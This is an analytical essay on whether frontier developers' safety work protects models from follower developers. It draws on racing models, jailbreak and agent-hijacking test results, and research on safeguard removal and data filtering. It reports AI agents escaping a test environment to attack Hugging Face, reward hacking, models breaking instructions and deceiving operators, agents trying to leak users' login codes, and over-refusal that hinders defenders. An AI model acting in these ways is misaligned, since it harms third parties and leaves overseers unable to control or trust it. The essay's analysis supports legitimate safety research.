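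Adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only the weaker teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. For example, with e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Armstrong and colleagues still thought encouraging groups to merge would usually help more than dividing them, and that building trust or sharing discoveries could reduce enmity.

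The race model can't show whether followers are dangerous, because it counts only the winner's safety and assumes that the other teams do no harm once one has won. That assumption would make the residual risk from followers zero, but real followers go on to release their own models.

Two more recent models share this assumption but let companies watch and respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each decide when to stop developing for good. Only the more advanced company's technology affects the chance of disaster. Each company is tempted to continue as long as the percentage increase in its profits from further progress is greater than the added risk of disaster. If the companies see each other's decisions immediately, both stop by the time this temptation disappears, but never before a monopolist would.

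If a company learns only slowly that its rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. This result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because it concerns a different kind of information. Knowing that a rival is nearly as capable encourages a company to hurry, but seeing that the rival has stopped makes it safer to stop too.

Even this kind of transparency can backfire when trust is moderate, because a company that can quickly detect when its rival stops may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. If a company is almost sure that its rival would never stop, it races regardless of what it can observe.

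*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) then allows companies to pause and start again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest speed of AI development. Disaster becomes possible only when the most advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge. Each company's profits grow at a yearly rate of α − β if both race and g(α − β) if both keep pace with safety knowledge, where α is the gain from a company's own progress and β is the loss from its rival's.

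Starting level with each other and with safety knowledge, the two companies do at least as well by pacing themselves as by racing once the hazard rate from racing reaches

(1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose that racing makes profits grow by 40% a year and safety advances half as fast as AI can. The companies then prefer to race unless racing has a hazard rate of at least 20% a year. This threshold is so high because the companies count only their own lost profits. Above that rate, a leader may pause and let the follower catch up, but Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies' AI. Pacing also becomes harder if companies can hide new capabilities until release, because one can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

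Safety knowledge in this model protects both companies equally, so spillover is in effect complete. Only the leader's position affects the hazard, so the follower can race to catch up without adding any danger. The assumption that followers add no risk is important to remember when using the model to argue for a slower frontier.

Researchers disagree on whether the prospect of a large enough disaster would stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it would not. If a company expects the same disaster whether it or its rival deploys first, the disaster doesn't affect its choice, however bad it would be, and the company cares only about who wins. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result because in their models one company's restraint can lower the risk or lead its rival to hold back too.

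Companies may also spend a smaller share of their resources on safety as their number grows. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause disaster. Beyond a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects to be worse off if it achieves its goal. Giving each company more resources always brings AI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the number of companies is above or below that threshold.

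In Case A, if competition raised each leader's risk from 0.2% to 1%, total risk would rise from 10.1% to 12.2%. Halving the followers' risk would change the total by more. In Case B, the leaders account for nearly all the risk, so competitive pressure on them would matter far more.

### Why more developers make a harmful release likelier

A developer can release a dangerous model without being reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, but can each take some action alone. If each member acts whenever they think it would do good, the action will happen too often, because the most optimistic member can go ahead even when the group's average judgement is against it.

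In their model, the true value of the action is V*, and each of N people estimates it with an independent random error. If the action is harmful, so that V* is negative, each person has some probability p of wrongly thinking it good. The chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

This is the same calculation as for total risk, but p is now the chance of a mistaken judgement. If V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of getting it wrong. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50% with four people, 75% with eight (about the number of companies near the frontier in mid-2026) and 82% with ten.

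The model fits open-weight releases well in one respect, because a company can't take them back, but it fits less well in others. Companies also want to make money, so they might release a harmful AI system even if they judge its effects correctly. Their errors also aren't independent, since they use some of the same tests and can read each other's results. If every company relied on the same test, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release would stay at 16% no matter how many companies there were.

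The curse also affects agreements that need everyone's consent. If eight companies must all agree to a safety standard, the company that most underestimates the standard's value can block it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council.

One answer is for each decision-maker to be more cautious. Someone who is about to act alone can treat the others' reluctance as evidence against acting. If V* varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two people should each act only when their estimate is above 0.54, and four only when it is above 1, compared with zero for one person deciding alone. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that people who allow for their own fallibility need not be subject to the curse.

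People can also share their evidence or accept a group decision. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend some experiments on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) until they had discussed the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, which produced guidelines for continuing the work. AI developers would find it harder to do this, because they are commercial rivals in different countries and may not know who else is about to release a similar model.

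A serious objection to asking everyone to follow the group is that people who defied their contemporaries started much of what we now regard as progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as evidence against their principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier generations may have been too obedient for other reasons.

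This history is a reason not to let the most cautious company decide whether each open-weight model is released, since most releases may do more good than harm. It is much less reassuring about a release that could cause a catastrophe. A leaked document or an unpopular invention can do a lot of damage, but society usually survives and learns from it, which may not be true of a catastrophe.

### Correlated failures

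The formula for R assumes that developers' failures are independent. But many developers use similar methods, and some train on each other's outputs. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers connecting the two fields on the question of whether individually safe systems are safe together. It quotes a concern that AI agents built partly from the same components could share vulnerabilities.

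In Case A, suppose that the ten followers' models have the same flaws, so that in any given year either all of them cause a catastrophe or none do. Each still has a 1% risk, but total risk falls from 10.1% to 1.6%. Cutting the leaders' risk tenfold would lower total risk to about 1.1%, and so would halving the followers' risk. It is therefore no longer clear that the next ten units of effort should go to the followers.

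Total risk has fallen only because the formula counts years with at least one catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is still about one per decade, but they would now come ten at a time. The lower figure is the right one for a disaster that ends civilisation, since that can happen only once. But ten large cyberattacks in the same year could be worse than ten spread over a century, because emergency services and repair teams would have to deal with all of them together.

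Shared flaws also make it dangerous to treat safety measures as independent. Developers often rely on several layers of protection, hoping that one will work if another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that some failures could defeat many layers at once. For example, many techniques depend on people or AI systems judging whether a model's work is good. If judging the work is not much easier than doing it, all of those techniques could fail together.

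A flaw like this can strengthen or weaken the case for concentrated research. A leader that finds and solves it could protect everyone, which would make b high. But if every follower has copied a leader's method and that method fails, they all fail together. It would then have been safer for some developers to use different methods, even slightly worse ones.

Similarity can also affect when companies release their models. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can deploy an AI now or test it first. Deploying early wins a larger share of the market, but that share is valuable only if the technology turns out to be safe. When the two technologies are similar, a company whose technology is safe is more likely to face a rival whose technology is also safe. An early lead over that rival then matters more, so both companies are more tempted to deploy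 before testing.

Similar technologies sometimes have the opposite effect. If one company's deployment shows whether the other's product is safe, each would like its rival to deploy first. Choi and colleagues find that this can lead too few companies to deploy, at least when testing beforehand is unreliable. But they assume that a company can withdraw a product once it proves unsafe. An open-weight developer that deploys first can't withdraw its model, so everyone remains exposed to the risk if the model proves unsafe.

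### Diminishing returns

The example assumes that each unit of effort halves a developer's remaining risk. In Case A, one unit that lowers a leader's risk from 0.2% to 0.1% removes 0.1 percentage points, and the next unit removes only half as much. One unit at a follower removes 0.5 points. So if effort works equally well everywhere, it should go first to the developers with the highest risk.

Safety effort may be less effective at followers than at leaders, because users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models. But in Case A, spending ten units on followers is still better than spending ten on leaders, as long as each follower unit is at least about 8% as effective as a leader unit.

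A follower's first unit of safety effort could be unusually cheap, because basic tests might catch obvious dangers for little money. It could also be unusually expensive, because some tests cost about the same at any company. If ten followers each build a laboratory to test for biological weapons, they pay for it ten times, and a shared laboratory could save most of that money.

A follower's own effort may also stop helping beyond some point. Suppose a follower can offer only removable safeguards, and even the best of them lower its risk from 1% to just 0.8%. Total risk in Case A then stays at 8.3% or more, unless the follower withholds the weights or somebody else makes the model less dangerous, for example by repairing the software it can attack.

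### New followers

The number of followers also changes. If ten more enter in Case A, each with a 1% risk, residual risk rises from 9.6% to 18.2%. To keep it at its old level, all twenty followers would have to halve their risk. The number doesn't necessarily fall when a developer goes out of business, because people can keep using the weights it has already released.

Whether the number of relevant developers will grow depends on whether models become dangerous above a fixed amount of training compute or only when they are close to the largest models of their time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above any fixed amount will grow at an increasing rate up to 2028. But it forecasts that the number using at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model of their time will stay at about 15 a year, and the number using at least a third at about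 seven. These forecasts are very uncertain, and they count models rather than developers, each of which may release several.

If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, the first trend is the relevant one, and it may even be too low because training is becoming more efficient. If defences improve along with the frontier, so that only models close to it remain dangerous, the number of dangerous models may hardly grow. Those models would still come from different developers over time, and each newcomer would have to build its safety work from scratch or borrow it from someone else.

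## Does the leaders' safety work protect other developers' models?

In the hypothetical Case A, safety effort at the leaders lowered total risk as much as the same effort at the followers once the spillover, b, reached a quarter. Nobody has measured b for real developers, but there is evidence about what followers can copy, how much of it they use, and how their models behave in tests.

### What followers can copy, and what it costs them

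The basic methods for training a model to refuse harmful requests are public. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Constitutional AI*, for example, describes a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the improved versions. Another developer that uses this method still has to choose the principles, pay for the training and check that the model doesn't also refuse harmless requests, but this costs little compared with building the model.

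The stronger reason for developers to do less safety work may be commercial, because refusals annoy customers. Z.ai gained a prominent user in July 2026 because its model was less restrictive. Hugging Face turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 while fighting off an attacker, after a commercial frontier model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

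Evaluation tools spread easily too. AISI gives away Inspect, a program for testing AI models, and CAISI used it to test GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a public index of AI models. The index gives models credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects, because a model that refused everything would come first if only refusals counted.

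Such tests show a follower where its model is weak, but the follower has to pay to fix the faults. It also needs its own experts in the most dangerous subjects, since evaluators often keep their test questions on those subjects private. It may also prefer not to publish the results. Z.ai reported GLM-5.2's scores on coding tests but, as CAISI notes, none on safeguards.

Safety frameworks cost almost nothing to copy. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote one for China. It has a yellow line, beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards, and a red line, beyond which its developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the framework to 18 models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication.

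No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most were also in it for biology and chemistry. Newer models tended to score lower on safety in hacking, persuasion and collusion between AI agents. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results are only weak evidence of how dangerous current models are.

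Shanghai AI Lab's tests suggest that safety methods spread between developers. The lab ran some of them with Inspect, and 13 of the 18 models it tested were open-weight ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. But the lab doesn't decide when those companies release a model. A company that applied the lab's framework to itself would have to be ready to suspend profitable work, which costs far more than writing a framework. Regulators may not press companies to do so. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who says that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open models either.

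Employees who change companies bring unpublished knowledge, such as which tests give misleading results. Their new employer has to pay them well and give them computing power and a say in decisions. xAI recruited its founding team in 2023 partly from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, yet three years later the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Hiring people from a safety-conscious company evidently doesn't bring over its safety practices unless the new employer wants them.

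A follower may also copy refusals through distillation, even without meaning to. If its training data includes refusals from the leader's model, its own model will learn to refuse similar requests. But developers usually discard bad answers, and a refusal is useless as an example of how to solve a programming problem. To copy the refusals thoroughly, a follower would have to send the leader's model many harmful requests, which would use up queries and attract attention. Distillation also doesn't copy protections outside the model, such as a classifier that blocks requests. The follower learns at most that a blocked request was forbidden.

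Among the safety work that developers share, free classifiers are the closest to a finished product. Mistral's Shieldstral, a small open-weight model, screens text and images against rules written in ordinary language, and Mistral claims that it matches models seven times its size. Mistral is a follower, not a leader, and the Future of Life Institute gave it an F. OpenAI released a similar tool, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025.

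A developer that uses a free classifier still has to write the rules, run the classifier on every request and deal with false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous. If its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, it stops 95 dangerous requests and about 50,000 innocent ones. A follower that competes for customers may decide that this blocks too many innocent requests. And anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the classifier out.

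### Known defences that some developers don't use

Closed, well-funded developers don't always adopt each other's defences either. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading closed models with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts helped design on each model, in five areas including biological weapons and hacking. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

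| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert-guided search | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The techniques were public, and at least two companies had working defences against them. FAR.AI concludes that developers could prevent these failures with existing engineering. It has published a minimum standard that lists the attacks a frontier model should withstand.

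Google's failure is the more surprising of the two, because Google DeepMind is one of the three companies that publish the most safety research and had the expertise. A company can evidently do a lot of safety research without building the relevant defences into a particular product. If that happens inside one company, publishing the research won't be enough to protect other developers' models.

Before anyone tampers with it, a follower's open-weight model isn't necessarily easier to misuse than a rich company's closed model. The two models that withstood FAR.AI's techniques could still fail against new ones, because FAR.AI used only known techniques.

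### How followers' models behave in tests

In 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that, with public jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers to harmful requests in 95 to 100% of tests, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads while working for someone else. DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out its user's two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, versus 4% for the American models.

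GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026, at least when the harmful intent was obvious. CAISI gave it 30 single-message requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as sabotage, and it refused most of them. CAISI then repeated the requests using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

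CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten of the attack-building tasks in ExploitBench, each with a limit of 300 messages. CAISI counted how many messages passed before the model or its safeguards stopped the work, but GLM-5.2 never refused.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct, so some of the detailed answers may have been useless.

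GLM-5.2's best results were on agent hijacking. CAISI hid instructions for four malicious tasks in emails, calendar events and documents, using the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model. None of these attempts hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

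The nonprofit SaferAI reached a harsher verdict. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused no offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) in SaferAI's tests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking benchmark on it.

The two sets of results are compatible because GLM-5.2 seems to react to a stated bad purpose more than to the work itself. CAISI's 30 requests stated such a purpose, whereas its ExploitBench tasks and SaferAI's tasks asked for work that a legitimate security tester or biologist might also need. Both organisations found that GLM-5.2 did such hacking work without objection. In biology, it evidently refused some of CAISI's questions but none of SaferAI's tasks, possibly because dual-use tasks seem more innocent than the questions CAISI chose.

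The difference between GLM-5.2 and the American models also partly reflects the test set-up, not only how each company trains its models. CAISI tested the American models as the public can use them, with any classifiers running, and tested GLM-5.2 without added safeguards, as someone who had downloaded it would use it. This is still the right comparison when considering an attacker, who would face all of the closed system's safeguards but could run the open-weight model without any added ones.

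Opus 4.7's many refusals can also hinder defenders who need help understanding an attack. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use work, but that doesn't show good judgement either. A good safeguard would stop most attackers and few defenders, and neither SaferAI's result nor the ExploitBench test measures both rates.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai designed GLM-5.3's new safeguards to distinguish harmful activity from legitimate uses, such as fixing bugs, teaching security or authorised testing. But Pogorelec describes tests in which the security company Irregular gave the released model 13 multi-stage offensive scenarios, and it refused none of them.

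When GLM-5.3's safeguards did operate, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on safeguarded Claude models. This result comes from a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but Irregular's result is consistent with it.

GLM-5.2 was strongest at resisting hijacking, a protection its customers want. A company that lets an AI agent read its email suffers directly if a stranger hijacks the agent, whereas a model's refusal to build an attack mainly protects outsiders. Followers may therefore copy the leaders' methods more readily when their customers benefit. One exception is an open-weight model from Nvidia. In independent tests described by iAfrica, hidden instructions compromised it 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world, so lack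 of money can't be the reason.

### Can safeguards survive the release of the weights?

Safeguards on open-weight models rarely last, because anyone who downloads the weights can easily remove the safeguards. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals in a copy of GLM-5.3 and that it could still do most of its normal tasks. Most attackers wouldn't need to make such a change themselves. In 2025, Hugging Face already hosted thousands of versions of open-weight models with their safeguards removed, according to Özcan and colleagues.

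Copied refusals therefore protect outsiders only from people who won't look for an altered version of the model. Suppose one unit of a leader's effort produces a better refusal method, and a follower copies it, which halves the risk from those people and leaves the risk from everyone else unchanged. For b to reach a quarter, those people would have to account for about 32% of the follower's risk, since 1 − 0.32/2 is about 2^(−0.25). If they account for only 10%, b is about 0.07. The lower figure seems more plausible for the misuse of downloaded weights, because someone with the skill and persistence to cause severe harm can probably find an altered model.

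Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues trained models whose safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile retraining, where each step is a small adjustment to the weights. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that modest changes to the attack could defeat such safeguards. Özcan and colleagues note that some of these approaches have also been criticized for weakening useful abilities, but they think it is far too early to give up on them.

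Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model may work better than training the model to withhold it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models still lacked much of the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods that act after the main training.

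The protection failed when the researchers gave the models the missing information in the prompt. A filtered model can use a document its user supplies or a search tool finds, so filtering mainly stops people who don't already have the relevant material. Retraining on much more than 300 million tokens might also restore the knowledge. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1, but an attacker would struggle to find that much useful text on biological weapons.

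Filtering may become more effective as models get larger. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, from January 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, and trained models across a hundredfold range of sizes. The largest filtered models were only as good at medicine as unfiltered models trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. But even the largest were far smaller than GLM-5.2, and weapons biology may be easier or harder than medicine to separate from other knowledge.

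Data filtering is one of the more promising forms of spillover, because a follower can copy the method cheaply and its effect lasts after the model is released. However, developers have to filter the data before the main training, so a company that builds on someone else's weights, as many followers can, inherits whatever knowledge is already in them. Filtering is also much less suited to preventing hacking, which relies on the same programming skills customers pay for. If one developer publishes an equally capable model without filtering its data, attackers can use that model instead.

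Developers can also test how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards were removed, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. Eric Wallace and colleagues described the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* in 2025. They trained one version for biology, with access to the web, and another for hacking. Both were less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below OpenAI's threshold for high risk in those fields.

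Such a test helps a developer decide whether to publish a model, but doesn't make the published model safer. Its result also depends on how well the developer imitates an attacker, and better tools may later let people get more capability from the same weights. OpenAI published its approach, so other developers can copy it. They would still need specialists, dangerous training tasks and a lot of computing power, and the result might be a reason not to release a model they had already paid for.

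### Can followers copy alignment?

Leaders' safety work could protect other developers' models much more against loss of control than against misuse. Attackers want to remove a model's refusals, but almost nobody who runs an AI agent wants it to deceive them or ignore their instructions, so well-meaning users have good reason to leave its alignment in place. If a leader found a reliable way to prevent loss of control and other developers adopted it, much of the benefit should last after their models are released, although users could still damage the alignment by accident.

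Some alignment methods look easy to copy. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained the model o3 to read and reason about written rules against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. Another developer could write similar rules and create its own training examples.

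The follower would find it harder to check whether the training had worked. OpenAI and Apollo built many artificial situations to test this, and still found some serious failures. The models also sometimes detected that they were being tested, so their good behaviour there may not carry over to real work. A follower that copied only the training could be unable to tell whether a model that looked aligned really was. A method that also needs work on each new model, such as studying its internal processes, would be more expensive.

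Developers face some commercial pressure to align their models, because customers don't want an agent that cheats. iAfrica quotes Zico Kolter of the safety company Gray Swan, who says that anyone hosting an open-weight model wants "reasonable alignment built in" by default. In December 2026 Gray Swan published results on reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without really doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest rates, but two closed models also had high rates, xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

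GLM-5.3 cheated in a similar way in Irregular's tests. Pogorelec reports that the model repeatedly output code it remembered from training, against its instructions, and reached correct answers that way. A developer that rewards such answers during training because they are correct may teach the model to break rules. Irregular advises operators to check how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom.

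In *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*, Reuters counts at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents that used Chinese models. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control, whereas agents at American companies have. The leaders' greater effort on alignment has therefore not prevented the most serious known incidents, perhaps because the leaders have more capable agents and give them harder tasks.

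### Does distillation pass on a model's dispositions?

If followers inherited the leaders' good behaviour through distillation, alignment could spread at no extra cost. In the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a model's traits can pass to another model through data that seems unrelated to them. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers, then trained a student model on the numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

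Harmful traits passed on in the same way, even after the researchers screened the data. They trained a teacher model to behave badly, removed numbers with sinister associations from its output, and trained a student model on what was left. The student gave harmful answers to ordinary questions close to a tenth of the time.

But in the experiments, traits generally passed from teacher to student only when the two models started from the same or closely related weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved that a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, though the proof covers only models that start from the same weights.

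Claude and GLM presumably start from different weights, so distilling Claude into GLM probably wouldn't pass on Claude's hidden dispositions. GLM could still learn whatever is visible in Claude's text, such as a habit of admitting mistakes, and that could make it better behaved in ordinary work. Distillation gives much less assurance about rare situations, such as when an agent could disable its own monitoring, because the training data may contain no examples of them.

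Hidden traits are more likely to pass between models from the same family. For example, a company that builds on gpt-oss starts from OpenAI's weights, and if it also trains on answers from another version of gpt-oss, its model could inherit traits that nobody can see in the data. This somewhat supports Hedlin's proposal that American developers should release safer open-weight models, since other companies would build on them. But faults can spread in the same way. If GLM-5.3's tendency to break rules comes from its training, models that others build from it may break rules too.

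### Safety research that depends on open weights

Followers also contribute to the leaders' safety. When a developer publishes its weights, outsiders can retrain the model, examine its internal processes and repeat an experiment on the same version. They can't do most of this through a company's online service, where the company can change or withdraw the model at any time. For example, Qi and colleagues needed models they could attack by retraining, and their results would help any company considering releasing its weights.

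CAISI also benefited from open weights. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't depend on Z.ai for access, and Z.ai couldn't have given it a specially prepared version. A small developer that publishes its weights can in effect get free safety testing from governments and universities, though usually too late to influence the release.

Open-weight models are also less useful for studying the newest dangers, because the best of them are roughly half a year behind the leading companies' models. A method for examining GLM-5.2 might well work on a more capable model, but a failure that appears only in more capable models will show up first inside a leading company. Leading companies could let outside researchers examine their models under supervision without publishing the weights. But the researchers would need the company's permission, which it could refuse if it expected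 embarrassing results.

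## How dangerous is a capability by the time it has spread?

New dangers usually appear first at the leading companies, because they have the most capable models. This supports a good argument against worrying about followers. If a capability is most dangerous while it is new, the leaders' safety spending is already where it is most needed. By the time followers catch up, everyone else has had months to prepare.

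### Incidents at the leading companies

The best evidence for this reply is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that the agents escaped from ExploitGym, a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR investigated afterwards and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. SiliconANGLE reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials before Hugging Face cut them off.

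Few followers could have had this accident, because OpenAI was running some of the best hacking agents of the time, in very large numbers, on tasks that rewarded breaking into software. A follower's safety budget could not have prevented it. Reuters found no such escape among agents that used Chinese models. If loss of control were the only risk and stayed this concentrated, the world would resemble the hypothetical Case B, where nearly all the risk comes from the leaders.

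Incidents at leading developers don't show that followers are safe. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI could trace it because it ran the agents itself. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine may keep no records and has little reason to admit responsibility.

Suppose that in one year there are ten escapes by leaders' agents and ten by agents built on followers' models. If each of the leaders' incidents has a 50% chance of becoming public, the public hears of about five. If each of the followers' incidents has only a 5% chance, there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that the public hears of none of them.

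Victims notice some break-ins no matter who is behind them, so a wave of large accidents at followers would probably have left traces. But a victim may never learn that the intruder was an AI agent, or that nobody had told it to attack. The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence that followers have not had large accidents, but it is weak evidence that they have not had small ones.

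Followers may also have avoided such accidents only because their models were not yet capable enough to cause them. Epoch AI places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. If an accident like the one in July requires the skills that OpenAI's agents had then, open-weight agents might become able to cause one in early 2027.

### How long do defenders have?

AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders who can use the best closed models can prepare for misuse. The window became more important in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defences.

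Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that misuse could be catastrophic, but thinks a serious attempt to prevent the spread indefinitely would fail and also threaten people's freedom.

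Toner's argument starts from the falling cost of any fixed capability. A government that wants to regulate only the frontier can watch a few enormous computing clusters, but one that wants to stop people from using AI to attack a power grid has to watch more machines every year as the necessary computing gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

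Toner therefore wants society to use the buffer to become harder to hurt. She suggests preparing for hacking by teaching the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect, adding the newest AI capabilities to widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She offers these as examples, since she is not a security specialist. Many of these measures don't require AI.

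Delaying the spread of a capability can lengthen a buffer, and Toner supports modest delays. Better forecasts also lengthen it. If a leading developer's tests show in January that a dangerous capability will probably arrive in July, defenders gain six months to prepare without anyone postponing a release.

Defenders may also have less usable time than the full lag. If a leader tests a model privately for a month and defenders need another month to learn to use it, a six-month lag leaves them four months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a broadly comparable model, at the end of August. Even defenders who had access to Mythos Preview from the first day had less than five months before that release.

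Toner doesn't claim the buffer will always be long enough. Several dangers could arrive at once, and a new technique could suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 is close to an example of the latter, since Z.ai made it by further training GLM-5.2, which was already public.

### What did defenders do with Mythos Preview?

Anthropic released Mythos Preview early to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, which Fasano and colleagues say gave the defenders a head start over attackers. But their count of 10,000 or more vulnerabilities includes every flaw found, whether or not it has been repaired, and users remain exposed until a repair reaches them.

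Repairs to the Firefox browser are better documented. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, or about 30 a month, so the monthly rate rose about fourteenfold.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change partly to better models and partly to the team's much improved methods for directing them, running them on a large scale and separating real bugs from noise. Another organisation with the same model but less experience would probably have found fewer bugs.

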